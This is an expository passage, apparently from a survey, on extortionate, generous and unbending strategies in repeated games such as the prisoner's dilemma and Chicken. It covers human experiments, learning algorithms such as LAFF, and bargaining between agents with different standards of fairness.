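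Extortion works best against an agent that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score and considers nothing else. If this agent always defects, both players get 1. If it cooperates at random half the time, it gets 1.52 and the extortioner gets 2.56. If it always cooperates, it gets 1.91, its highest possible score. Any increase in its score raises the extortioner's by three times as much. Press and Dyson simulated such a learner against an extortion factor of 5, and in every run it reached its highest possible score of 1.59, while the extortioner got 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens. Remembering more of the past would not help the victim, because against a fixed strategy that remembers only one round, any long-memory strategy earns the same as some one-round-memory strategy.

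The victim does better than its security value throughout, so a builder who checks only for that would miss the extortion.

An extortioner can demand only so much. As the extortion factor rises, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33, but its victim's falls towards 1, which removes the victim's reason to cooperate. A victim that understands the situation can also refuse before then. If it defects, both score less, and the extortioner may lower its demand. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, except that an extortioner that has fixed its strategy and stopped watching the game will never notice the refusal.

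### How extortion fares against other strategies and people

Extortion fails when the other agent also enforces its own terms. If two agents each demand three times the other's gain, both demands can hold only if neither gains anything, so both get the mutual-defection payoff of 1. The same happens against tit-for-tat, which enforces equal payoffs. Extortioners therefore do badly once they become common. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortion can become established only in very small populations, or when two separate populations interact and the extortioners' population evolves more slowly than the other.

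Shulman describes a tournament run by Stewart and Plotkin in which an extortioner with a factor of 2 outscored its opponent in more matches than any other entrant except the constant defector. But the extortioner came second to last in total points.

Stewart and Plotkin also entered a generous counterpart. It keeps its shortfall from 3, the score for mutual cooperation, at twice its partner's, so it never outscores its partner, but two generous agents earn 3 each. It finished about one percentage point ahead of generous tit-for-tat, which was about five points ahead of ordinary tit-for-tat.

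*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested extortionate and generous strategies on people. Sixty students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without being told what their opponent was. Payoffs were a tenth of those used here, in euros. Each kind of strategy had a mild and a strong version, and the strong extortioner used a factor of 3. Against any of the four programs, students would have earned the most by cooperating in every round.

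The extortioners outscored the students, as their strategies mathematically guarantee. But students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds against them, compared with 67.7% against the generous programs, and the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners. The strong extortioner averaged 19 cents a round, about half the 37 cents it would have earned against a partner that always cooperated.

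Refusing to cooperate cost the students money. Against the strong extortioner, cooperating 10% less cost a student 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents, about 2.6 times as much. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion did not cooperate at all, compared with one in 30 of those facing generosity. Over half the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses these data, also questions whether selfish learning can fully explain how people adapt.

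People resist extortion less when they know they are playing a computer and have time to learn. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the strong treatments with 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether students knew they faced a computer. When students knew and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 and the generous one 2.26. Their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the other three conditions, where students played fewer rounds, did not know, or both, extortion earned no more than generosity.

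In open systems where people deal with software, telling them that an agent is a program is good practice for other reasons, but it may make them more willing to accept unfair terms from it.

Extortion also lasts longer when something outside the game rewards it. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), people played one another for 49 rounds. In some groups, a player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than their partner. Cooperation was 55% without the bonus and 35% with it, and extortioners did not soften when their partners resisted. Extortion was profitable only because of the bonus. Before it was added, extortioners' earnings were lower than those of generous players in the groups with no bonus. Leaderboards and contracts that reward agents for beating their counterparties could have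 the same effect. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found that extortion also emerges readily when one player has more strategic power than the other.

### Strategies that make greed expensive

Press and Dyson assumed a fixed extortioner and a partner that adapts. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reverse the roles and ask which fixed strategies would lead an adapting extortioner to give up extortion. They call a strategy unbending if, against it, the extortioner's score does not depend on the scale of the extortioner's probabilities (the 1/26 in the example) and falls whenever the extortioner raises its factor χ. An extortioner seeking the highest score will then lower χ towards 1, an even split.

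A greedier demand can lower the extortioner's own score against a generous strategy with a factor of 2. The generous agent enforces 3 − *s*ᵧ = 2(3 − *s*ₓ), while the extortioner enforces *s*ₓ − 1 = χ(*s*ᵧ − 1). Only one pair of scores satisfies both equations, and it gives the extortioner (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1), which falls as χ increases.

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's score against constant cooperation | Extortioner's score against the generous agent | Generous agent's score |
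|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

An extortioner scores higher with a larger extortion factor if its partner always cooperates. Against the generous agent, each increase in the factor lowers both scores, because the generous agent responds to the extra defections by defecting more itself. The extortioner still outscores its partner, but it would have scored higher by being fair.

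Chen and Fu find four classes of such strategies. One contains every zero-determinant strategy more generous than the extortioner, with tit-for-tat as a limiting case. Another contains PSO Gambler, a strategy found by an optimisation algorithm. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never cooperates after exploiting its partner. It cooperates about half the time after its partner exploits it and 12% of the time after mutual defection. An extortioner with a factor of 2 gets 2.0 against PSO Gambler, compared with 3.5 against a constant cooperator.

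Whether a strategy is unbending can depend on the payoffs. When one player cooperates and the other defects, they earn 5 in total, compared with 2 when both defect. With these payoffs, an extortioner earns more against win-stay, lose-shift by raising its extortion factor. It gets 2 with a factor close to 1, 2.36 with a factor of 3, and up to 2.67 with higher factors.

In another version of the game, the payoffs are 2 for defecting alone, 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating alone. One-sided cooperation then earns the pair −1 in total, which is worse than mutual defection, so both players' averages can fall below 0. The relation the extortioner imposes multiplies its losses as well as its gains. With a factor of 3, the extortioner averages −0.52 against win-stay, lose-shift, which averages −0.17. Chen and Fu show that in games of this type win-stay,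 lose-shift is unbending and outscores every extortioner.

Unbending strategies also do well in populations. In simulations with 100 agents, Chen and Fu found that PSO Gambler, generous strategies and tit-for-tat were more common than average, while extortioners almost disappeared when selection was strong. PSO Gambler has an advantage over an extortioner with a factor of 2 in any population of three or more. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) limits interactions to those within a structured population, where the share of PSO Gamblers stays almost constant as the extortioners become greedier.

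The guarantee covers only extortioners that want a high score and revise their demands when the score falls. Against one that never revises, the generous agent in the table earns 1.40 instead of the 1.91 it would have earned by giving in, and this loss continues for as long as the match lasts. A malicious agent, or one competing for a bonus, may also accept the lower score. The guarantee also depends on the unbending agent holding out. Chen and Fu modelled pairs in which both sides adapt and found that the unbending side could still enforce fairness if it kept some of its firmness, but they acknowledge that people often give up too early. Learning algorithms can have the same weakness, yielding to an opponent that commits first.

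Chen and Fu also do not address how to recognise extortion, which is hard to spot in a stranger whose moves are partly random. Exploiters need not follow a fixed formula either. Knight, Harper and colleagues ran a tournament of 204 strategies (*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2019), and the best performers cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. Such an opponent would probably treat an unbending agent fairly, but that agent's firmness would not help weaker agents.

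Not every unbending strategy is fair. PSO Gambler never cooperates after exploiting its partner, so after a single accidental defection against an unconditional cooperator, it would keep defecting, scoring 5 to 0 each round, until another mistake occurred. It deters extortioners, but a designer looking for a fairness norm would do better with the generous class.

### Keeping a running count

All these strategies judge a partner by one or two recent rounds. *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity* (Li et al., 2022) studies a rule called CURE, in which an agent tracks the number of its partner's defections minus its own over the whole relationship. The agent cooperates while this difference is within a set tolerance and defects otherwise.

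A CURE agent with a tolerance of one keeps cooperating if its partner defects once by accident. If the partner slips again, the agent defects once, which brings the imbalance back to one, and then resumes cooperating. A partner that also uses CURE does not retaliate, because by its own count it has still defected more often. Two tit-for-tat agents would still be retaliating over the first mistake.

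An agent with this kind of tolerance loses little against a constant defector. The CURE agent cooperates twice, then defects for the rest of the match. Over 100 rounds it scores 98 and the defector 108, whereas each would have scored 300 if both had cooperated. Generous tit-for-tat would score about 67 and give the defector about 233, because it forgives at the same rate no matter how often the other agent has defected.

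The count also limits extortion. The imbalance cannot exceed two, and each one-sided defection puts the defector 5 points further ahead, so no partner can finish more than 10 points ahead, however long the match (leaving aside the CURE agent's own mistakes). An extortioner that insists on a multiple of its partner's gains therefore ends up with about 1 point a round, as it does against tit-for-tat.

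In simulations, Li and colleagues found that CURE could become established even in a population of defectors. In their online experiment, CURE predicted people's choices better than other rules did, especially when the game included errors.

A roving defector can still defect twice without retaliation against every CURE agent it meets, once more than tit-for-tat allows. Setting the tolerance therefore requires weighing the expected rate of mistakes against how easily defectors can find new victims.

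Counting defections also treats them all as equal, although some favours take far more work than others. *Believing others* (Sen, 2002) uses a running balance, designed for open agent systems, among agents that deliver packages for one another. Each agent records the work another has saved it, minus the work it has done for that agent, and uses the balance to set its probability of helping again. Selfish agents did worse than reciprocating ones in the long run, but they gained from the first favour each reciprocating agent offered them.

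## Learning algorithms that adapt to strangers without rewarding exploitation

The strategies in the last section are fixed rules for one game, the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that meets many kinds of partners in many kinds of games has to learn how to treat each one. But a partner that knows how the agent learns can manipulate what it learns.

### How a learner ends up serving a bully

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) illustrates the problem with the game of Chicken, in which two agents each choose to yield or to insist. The row agent's payoff again comes first.

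| | Other yields | Other insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| **Insist** | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the column agent insists in every round. The row agent gets 0.25 by yielding and 0 by insisting, so if it learns to maximize its own payoff, it settles on yielding, and the column agent gets 1 each round. If they took turns insisting, each would average 0.625.

A leader is an agent that keeps to one strategy and lets its partner adjust. A follower learns what its partner does and plays the best response. A bully is a leader that claims as much as it can for itself and leaves the follower just enough to make following worthwhile. Extortioners are bullies in this sense. A leader can also be fair, for instance by taking turns and penalising a partner that takes extra turns.

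S++, one of the more effective algorithms for repeated games, switches between leader and follower strategies according to how much each earns. Against a committed bully, following earns the most, so S++ follows, which gives anyone who knows this a reason to deploy a bully against it.

The usual measure of a learning algorithm, regret, does not show whether the algorithm rewards exploitation. An agent's regret after *T* rounds is *T* × μ minus the total it earned, where μ is a benchmark payoff per round. If regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than *T*, the average shortfall shrinks towards zero, whereas an agent with linear regret keeps losing about the same amount every round. The most common version, external regret, sets μ to the average payoff of the best single action against the moves the opponent actually made. Against a bully that always insists, that action is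 yielding. Every algorithm with sublinear external regret must therefore yield in almost every round, which gives the bully close to 1 per round.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) examines whether a no-regret learner can limit a strategic opponent to the payoff that the opponent can guarantee itself against any no-regret learner. In Chicken, that guaranteed payoff is already about 1, the highest in the game, so limiting the opponent to it would not protect the learner.

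### A fair target that an agent can enforce

To resist a bully, an agent needs to know what payoff it should be getting instead. DiGiovanni and Tewari use the egalitarian bargaining solution, the outcome that maximizes the smaller of the two agents' gains over their security values. In Chicken, each agent's security value is 0.25, which it can guarantee itself by yielding. Taking turns yielding gives each a gain of 0.375, and no other arrangement gives the worse-off agent a larger gain. The agents coordinate their turns with a public random signal, such as a coin flip.

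The target also has to be enforceable. Let *u* be the partner's average payoff under the arrangement, *s* its security value, and *r* the most it can gain by breaking the arrangement for one round. If an agent can punish for *K* rounds, the arrangement is enforceable when

*Ku* ≥ *Ks* + *r* + ε,

where ε is a small positive margin. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives *u* = 3, *s* = 1 and *r* = 2. One round of punishment is just too little, because 3 is less than 3 + ε. Two rounds are enough, since 6 exceeds 4 + ε. In Chicken, a partner that departs from turn-taking always loses at least 0.25 by it, so the arrangement needs no punishment at all.

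### How LAFF chooses between leading and following

DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm, LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), allows for three classes of opponent. Bounded-memory opponents play a fixed strategy that depends only on the last few rounds, as bullies and tit-for-tat do. Followers learn a best response once LAFF's behaviour settles, and they may accept any deal or hold out for their egalitarian share. Adversarial opponents may do anything.

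LAFF has four sub-strategies, which DiGiovanni and Tewari call experts.

| Expert | Meant for | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Follower | Bounded-memory opponents | Learns the best response by trial and error, but starts punishing if its own average stays below a fairness threshold |
| Bully Leader | Followers that accept any deal | Enforces the deal that is best for LAFF |
| Egalitarian Leader | Followers that hold out for a fair share | Enforces the egalitarian solution |
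| Conditional Maximin | Adversarial opponents | Plays the safe strategy, but starts punishing if the opponent earns about its egalitarian share or more |

This scheme punishes by following the Egalitarian Leader, an expert that plays its half of the fair arrangement unless the partner has departed from it in the last few rounds. In that case, the expert plays whatever holds the partner to the lowest payoff. It uses the shortest punishment that satisfies the enforceability condition and ignores anything the partner did before the arrangement began.

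LAFF tries the experts in descending order of target payoff. It starts with the Conditional Follower and then tries the Bully Leader, both with the payoff a successful bully would get as the target. Next it lowers the target to the egalitarian payoff and tries the Conditional Follower again, followed by the Egalitarian Leader. It then lowers the target to its security value and tries the Conditional Follower one last time. If this fails too, it stays with Conditional Maximin. At the end of each block of rounds, LAFF moves on only if the current expert's average payoff falls short of the target by more than an allowance for bad luck, which shrinks as more rounds are played.

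When LAFF plays Chicken against an agent that always insists, its Conditional Follower first learns to yield. This earns an average of about 0.25, below the threshold of 0.625, so it starts punishing by insisting in about half the rounds, as the coin flip directs. The bully gets 1 when LAFF yields and 0 when both insist, an average of 0.5. LAFF then tries the Bully Leader, which does worse because both agents insist and get nothing. It eventually switches to Conditional Maximin, which yields until it detects that the bully is earning too much, then punishes for the rest of the game. The bully ends up with about 0.5 a round, less than the 0.625 it could have had by taking turns. LAFF gets 0.125, half of what it would have earned by giving in.

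Against tit-for-tat, LAFF fails to reach the bully's payoff and then switches to taking turns. Against a follower that accepts any deal, it bullies successfully, earning 1 and leaving the follower 0.25. So LAFF is fair only to agents that can resist unfair deals. A designer who wants a fair agent would have to remove the Bully Leader and give up what LAFF earns by bullying.

### What LAFF guarantees

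LAFF first guarantees that, with high probability, its regret is sublinear against every opponent it covers. The benchmark is the payoff of the best possible reply against a bounded-memory strategy, the bully or egalitarian payoff against a follower, and the security value against an adversary. Regret over *T* rounds grows at most roughly as *T*^(2/3), so the bound on the average shortfall per round falls roughly as *T*^(−1/3). Reducing that bound to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

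The second guarantee covers exploiters, meaning bounded-memory opponents that deny LAFF its fairness threshold and would earn more than their egalitarian share if LAFF just played safe. With high probability, such an opponent has linear regret relative to any payoff above its egalitarian share, so it may still get that share but cannot keep getting more.

Both guarantees require strong assumptions: the agents know each other's payoffs, share a random signal and have short memories of a known length. The guarantees also assume that bounded-memory opponents give every action at least some probability, and that followers either accept anything enforceable or demand exactly the egalitarian share. The first guarantee excludes adversaries that do well against the safe strategy, because LAFF cannot distinguish them from exploiters. The second holds only where the egalitarian solution is enforceable.

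DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF against other algorithms in 11 games of 200,000 rounds each. The table gives average payoffs when the bully plays the first role in each game. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, acts here as a plain follower.

| Algorithm facing the bully | Its payoff | Bully's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| S++ | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| LAFF | 0.49 | 0.61 |
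| Another bully | 0.44 | 0.48 |

LAFF loses more to a bully than the followers do, but the bully also gains far less. A second LAFF agent in the bully's place gets 0.77 against LAFF, more than any other algorithm in the set, so a builder who expects to meet LAFF does best by entering LAFF. But a bully paired with Q-learning is also an equilibrium, and if two builders both try to be the bully, each gets less than half a point.

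LAFF earns 0.90 against Q-learning, almost as much as the 0.91 a bully earns. If all partners use either Q-learning or LAFF, a builder in the first role does better with LAFF than with a bully once about 6% of the partners use LAFF. Part of LAFF's success in a mixed population thus comes from exploiting agents that do not resist.

In three of the 11 games, LAFF's regret was linear against opponents that the theory covers or nearly covers. DiGiovanni and Tewari suspect that the switching tests are hard to tune and that the games may have been too short. The second possibility is worrying because the games lasted 200,000 rounds, while a partner in an open system may leave after ten. Deterrence also depends on publicity, because a builder who has never heard of LAFF has no reason to avoid deploying a bully against it.

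### Tit-for-tat for games without a "defect" button

LAFF works from a small table of payoffs, but in a video game or a market, an agent faces thousands of situations, and often no single move is clearly a defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, extended tit-for-tat to such games with a method called approximate Markov tit-for-tat.

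Before it meets a partner, the agent trains neural networks by playing against itself. It learns a cooperative policy, which maximises the two players' combined reward, and a selfish policy, in which each player maximises its own. It starts with the cooperative policy when it plays with a real partner. Each time the partner moves, the agent estimates how much more the partner stands to gain from that move than from the cooperative one, and adds the difference to a running debit. When the debit passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. It then clears the debit and cooperates again.

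Coins, one of the test games, shows how long the punishment must last. Two agents collect coins on a grid, and each coin has the colour of one of them. Any coin gives its collector 1 point, but if it is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2 points. If both colours are equally common and each agent takes only its own, each earns half a point per coin on average. If both take everything they can reach and each gets half of the coins, their average is zero. A stolen coin adds about 1 point to the debit, and the thief's earnings fall by about half a point per coin when both play selfishly, so the punishment must last for more than two coins.

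Lerer and Peysakhovich found that agents using this method cooperated with one another in Coins and in a version of the video game Pong, and that selfish partners could not take much advantage of them. A selfish agent that trained against such a partner learned to cooperate, because exploitation brought no gain. The method therefore both limits the harm from a selfish entrant and gives the entrant a reason to change.

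Their theoretical result requires a patient partner and assumes that any two agents' cooperative policies are compatible. The second assumption fails in Chicken, where the highest combined payoff, 1.25, is reached when one agent insists and the other yields, regardless of which one insists. Two agents trained separately could each learn to insist, then collide and punish each other for defecting. A later variant of tit-for-tat that accepts several standards of fairness is designed for such cases. The threshold also allows an exploiter that moves between partners to gain something from each.

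### No learner suits every partner

A learner may fail even with a partner that is willing to cooperate. DiGiovanni and Tewari give an example from the prisoner's dilemma with two possible partners, one that always cooperates and one that cooperates until either side defects, then defects forever. Both behave identically as long as the learner cooperates, so it can tell them apart only by defecting. With the payoffs used earlier, a learner that never defects gets 3 a round from the first partner instead of the 5 it could have had. If it defects once to test the second partner, it gets at most 1 a round afterwards instead of 3, so either approach loses at least 2 a round with one of the partners.

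In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every possible adaptive partner, even if each partner is certain to cooperate with some fixed strategy. The proof chooses a partner that defeats the given learner. If the learner eventually settles on a strategy, the partner can be one that would have cooperated only with a strategy the learner has stopped trying. If the learner keeps exploring, the partner can be one that cooperates only with agents that stick to one strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest looking for guarantees that cover only partners that adapt rationally. This would exclude most of the perverse partners in the proof, but open systems do not screen entrants for rationality.

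*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same difficulty through the definition of regret. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents cooperate for 100 rounds and score 300 each. External regret compares this with the 500 an agent would have scored by always defecting if its partner had kept cooperating regardless. By that measure tit-for-tat has a regret of 200 points, and two learners that keep external regret low can only end up defecting against each other. But a tit-for-tat partner would have retaliated, so constant defection would have earned only 104.

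Liu and colleagues propose a measure called repeated policy regret, which takes the partner's reactions into account. In the example, the best alternative is to defect only in the last round, which scores 302, so regret is 2 points however long the match lasts. They show that this regret is still linear in the worst case. To keep it sublinear, they have to limit how strongly strategies depend on the distant past, which rules out partners that never forgive. A norm is therefore easier for newcomers to learn if its punishments expire, because they can break it once, see what happens and recover.

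But the new measure does not help against a bully. An agent that always insists does not react to what the learner does, so the best reply in hindsight is still to yield. Any algorithm that refuses to yield, as LAFF does, has to accept linear regret against that opponent to deter others.

### Selfish learners and fairer ones

Builders might still prefer selfish learners if those learners earn more. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy and colleagues compared them with learners that aim both to raise the players' combined payoff and to narrow the gap between their payoffs. These learners mostly accept changes of strategy that serve the first aim when the payoffs are close and the second when they are far apart.

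The first comparison used a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2. When both players learned selfishly, only about 6% of simulated pairs reached mutual cooperation. Replacing just one of them with a fairness-weighing learner led most pairs to cooperate. Starting from mutual defection, the fairness-weighing learner begins to cooperate occasionally because this raises the combined payoff. Its payoff then falls behind its partner's, so it favours cooperating only when its partner does. Eventually cooperation becomes profitable for the selfish learner too.

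A learner needs to optimize for both the combined payoff and equality. If it optimizes only for the combined payoff, it tends to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner defects. Optimizing only for equality leads to equal but low payoffs.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the more successful learning rule spread. Selfish learning won if players judged the rules after fewer than about 20 learning steps. If they judged them after about 60, the fairness-weighing rule could take over from a starting share of 0.1%. An entrant that stays only briefly therefore does better by being selfish.

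The result also has exceptions, including the game of Chicken above. Selfish learning can survive when taking turns gives a higher payoff than mutual yielding (0.625 versus 0.5 here). Two selfish learners then tend to reach an outcome with a high combined payoff, in which one always insists and the other always yields. Fairness-weighing learners would split that total equally but not increase it, so selection on average payoffs gives them no advantage and does not remove the unfairness.

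Fairness-weighing learners, like the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, need to know their partner's payoffs. The selfish learners in these simulations were naive and adjusted step by step to whatever raised their own payoffs, with no plan to exploit the other player's concern for fairness.

### When caution makes things worse

Learning-aware agents try to influence how their partners learn. In the best-known method, LOLA (2018), an agent accounts for how its own update will change its partner's next update. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) points out that LOLA needs the partner's internal parameters and learning rule, which a rival company's agent is unlikely to supply.

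Ganguly and colleagues examine a different precaution, making an agent averse to risk. In their example, the Stag Hunt, two agents that both hunt stag get 5 each, an agent that hunts stag alone gets −5, and an agent that hunts hare always gets 2. Hunting stag is better on average if the partner is more than 70% likely to do the same. An agent that subtracts half a standard deviation from any uncertain payoff needs to be about 87% sure of its partner. A risk-averse agent therefore gives up on cooperation sooner, which leaves both agents worse off.

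The paper proposes an agent that learns less from the results of hunting stag when its partner is unpredictable, so that a few random lapses do not make it stop. In one set of tests, it hunted stag more than 92% of the time despite heavy noise in the partner's choices. The case for this remedy is weaker than the case against hedging, because the paper is inconsistent about its main parameter. Positive values are risk-averse in the theory, but the value 1 is labelled risk-seeking in the main experiment, and in another test cooperation fell to about half at values of 1 and 2.

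The partners in these tests were noisy but did not try to exploit anyone. In the Stag Hunt, an agent cannot gain by defecting on a cooperator, because hunting hare yields 2 whatever the partner does. The game therefore includes fear of being let down but no greed, the temptation to exploit a cooperator. In a game with both, an agent that is slow to react to lapses would also be slow to react to an exploiter.

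### Trained agents among unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot is a set of multi-agent games for testing how trained agents interact with agents they have never met. Some tests put a few strangers into a group of trained agents. In one from *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), eight players earn rewards by collecting the same resource as each other, but one is a stranger that collects only one resource whatever the others do. The test measures whether the other seven can keep coordinating.

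The first version, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), includes an apple-harvesting game much like the one Hughes and colleagues used. The table gives average scores for three learning algorithms, trained either on each agent's own reward or on the group's.

| Partners | Trained on own reward | Trained on group reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only one another | 16 | 51 to 66 |
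| With strangers, first test | 16 | 16 to 25 |
| With strangers, second test | 16 to 17 | 6 to 13 |

Agents trained on the group's reward did three to four times as well as selfish agents when each type played among themselves, but they did worse than the selfish agents in the second test. They left apples unpicked, and nothing in their training had prepared them for agents that would take those apples. The selfish agents' scores could not fall much because they were already low. Even agents that moved at random scored 30 among themselves, because they did not strip the field.

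The layout of the game greatly affected scores. In a version with walled areas that a single agent can defend, the best selfish learner scored 99 among its own kind and between 81 and 97 with strangers. The same algorithm trained on the group's reward scored at most 26, so being able to keep others out protected the apples better than training on the group's reward did.

*Melting Pot Contest*, by Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, reports on a 2023 contest in which researchers trained agents for these games. Entrants were scored on their own agents' average reward, which does not distinguish between gains from cooperation and gains at the strangers' expense. *Beyond the high score* (2025), a reanalysis, found that the top entries tended to do well in tests that did not require cooperative ability. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the entrants' earnings with those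 of the agents they met, and argues for measuring more than the entrants' average. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), which describes a successor contest with language-model agents, also found significant gaps in how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

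## Bargaining with agents who hold, or claim, another standard of fairness

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat treats any profitable departure from its own version of cooperation as a defection. This works in games with one obvious way to cooperate. In games with several, two agents that both try to be fair can end up punishing each other, and an exploiter can present its demand as a standard of fairness.

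### How reasonable standards part ways

Stastny and colleagues illustrate the problem with a variant of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two agents want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers.

| | Other plays B | Other plays S |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The row agent prefers the outcome with payoffs (4, 1), and the column agent prefers (2, 2). They could also let a fair coin flip decide, which would give them 3 and 1.5 on average. Three common welfare functions each rank a different option highest. The utilitarian sum is highest at (4, 1), the egalitarian minimum is highest at (2, 2), and the Nash product of expected payoffs is highest with the coin flip.

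| Welfare function | Both play B | Both play S | Coin flip | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | Both play B |
| Lowest payoff | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Both play S |
| Product of payoffs | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | Coin flip |

All three functions are impartial, meaning that their values do not depend on which agent gets which payoff. Impartiality rules out some demands. Between (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial function would favour the second, so an agent that insisted on it could not appeal to fairness. If the outcomes were (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial function would support a fair coin flip.

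Impartiality does not settle the game in the table. A row agent that insists on B may sincerely want the largest total or may just want 4 points, and a column agent that insists on S may care about equality or may just want 2 points instead of 1. They would have to swap roles to show which motive they have, because a row agent that sincerely wants the largest total would then accept 1 point. Strangers in an open system may never get the chance to swap.

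The sum and the lowest payoff also depend on the units of each agent's payoffs. Halving the row agent's numbers turns (4, 1) and (2, 2) into (2, 1) and (1, 2). These tie on both the sum, which had favoured B, and the lowest payoff, which had favoured S. An agent that reports its own payoffs can therefore change the result under either standard by misstating them. The product still selects the coin flip, but it can leave one agent with less when there is more to share.

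### What trained agents do when their standards differ

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four games. Two of them, the prisoner's dilemma and Coins, each have one obvious cooperative outcome. The other two are a repeated version of the game above and an asymmetric version of Coins. In asymmetric Coins, the players can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and one of them profits more from it. A "disagreement coin" is for one player alone. The players earn the highest total by always taking the cooperation coin, but under a standard that also includes equality, the player who profits less may take a disagreement coin now and then.

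Stastny and colleagues paired agents that had trained separately. Some agents used approximate Markov tit-for-tat with one of two welfare functions, either the total payoff or the total minus a penalty for inequality. Others used LOLA, a learning-aware method with no explicit welfare function. The researchers scored each pair from 0 (a complete failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best possible result under whichever welfare function rated the pair higher).

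Separately trained agents generally cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and ordinary Coins. In the other two games, scores fell slightly when both agents had the same standard and steeply when their standards differed. Even LOLA agents had this problem in the repeated game, because separate training runs settled on different outcomes.

The table shows scores for tit-for-tat agents in asymmetric Coins, including a flexible version that accepts either standard.

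| First agent's standard | Second agent: total | Second agent: equality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two standards scored 0.12 when assigned to the players one way and 0.92 when swapped, probably because the players have different roles. If the player who profits less cares about equality, it takes disagreement coins, and a partner that counts only the total punishes it for defecting. If the standards are swapped, the partner would tolerate the other player taking those coins, but that player never does. Tolerance is not enough in the repeated (4, 1) game, where both agents have to make the same choice. If the row agent plays S for the sake of equality and the column agent plays B for the sake of the total, both get nothing, even though each claims less than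 the other would allow it.

The flexible agent has a list of standards it accepts and starts with one of them. If its partner's moves fit another standard on the list, it picks again at random from the list. It punishes only moves that fit no standard on the list. Making one of the two agents flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. In the repeated game, coordination failed only when the agents had no standard in common.

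### Why flexibility invites exploitation

A flexible agent adopts the standard of any partner that refuses to budge. Suppose each builder in the (4, 1) game decides whether its agent will accept either standard or only the one that favours it. Leaving aside the rounds lost while the agents find a common standard, the average payoffs are:

| | Column agent accepts either | Column agent insists on S |
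|---|---|---|
| **Row agent accepts either** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Row agent insists on B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The agents' builders are playing a game of Chicken, so the more flexible agents an open system has, the more a builder gains by entering a rigid one.

Stastny and colleagues also prove a limit on how well agents with different standards can do without becoming exploitable. Suppose the row agent plays its part of an equilibrium that yields (4, 1), while the column agent plays its part of one that yields (2, 2). The row agent cannot earn more than 2. If it could, a row agent in the (2, 2) equilibrium would gain by switching to the same strategy, so (2, 2) would not have been an equilibrium. By the same argument, the column agent cannot earn more than 1. They can therefore get at most (2, 1), and they must coordinate to reach it. For example, they could use a shared random signal to both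 play B a third of the time, both play S a third of the time, and mismatch otherwise.

### Accepting an unfair deal that also costs the other side

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a rule for reaching such compromises. His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 3 per round for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. The agents can read each other's code and so make binding agreements. Cooperating in every round gives them 12 each, which he takes to be the fair outcome. Without an agreement, they get 8 each.

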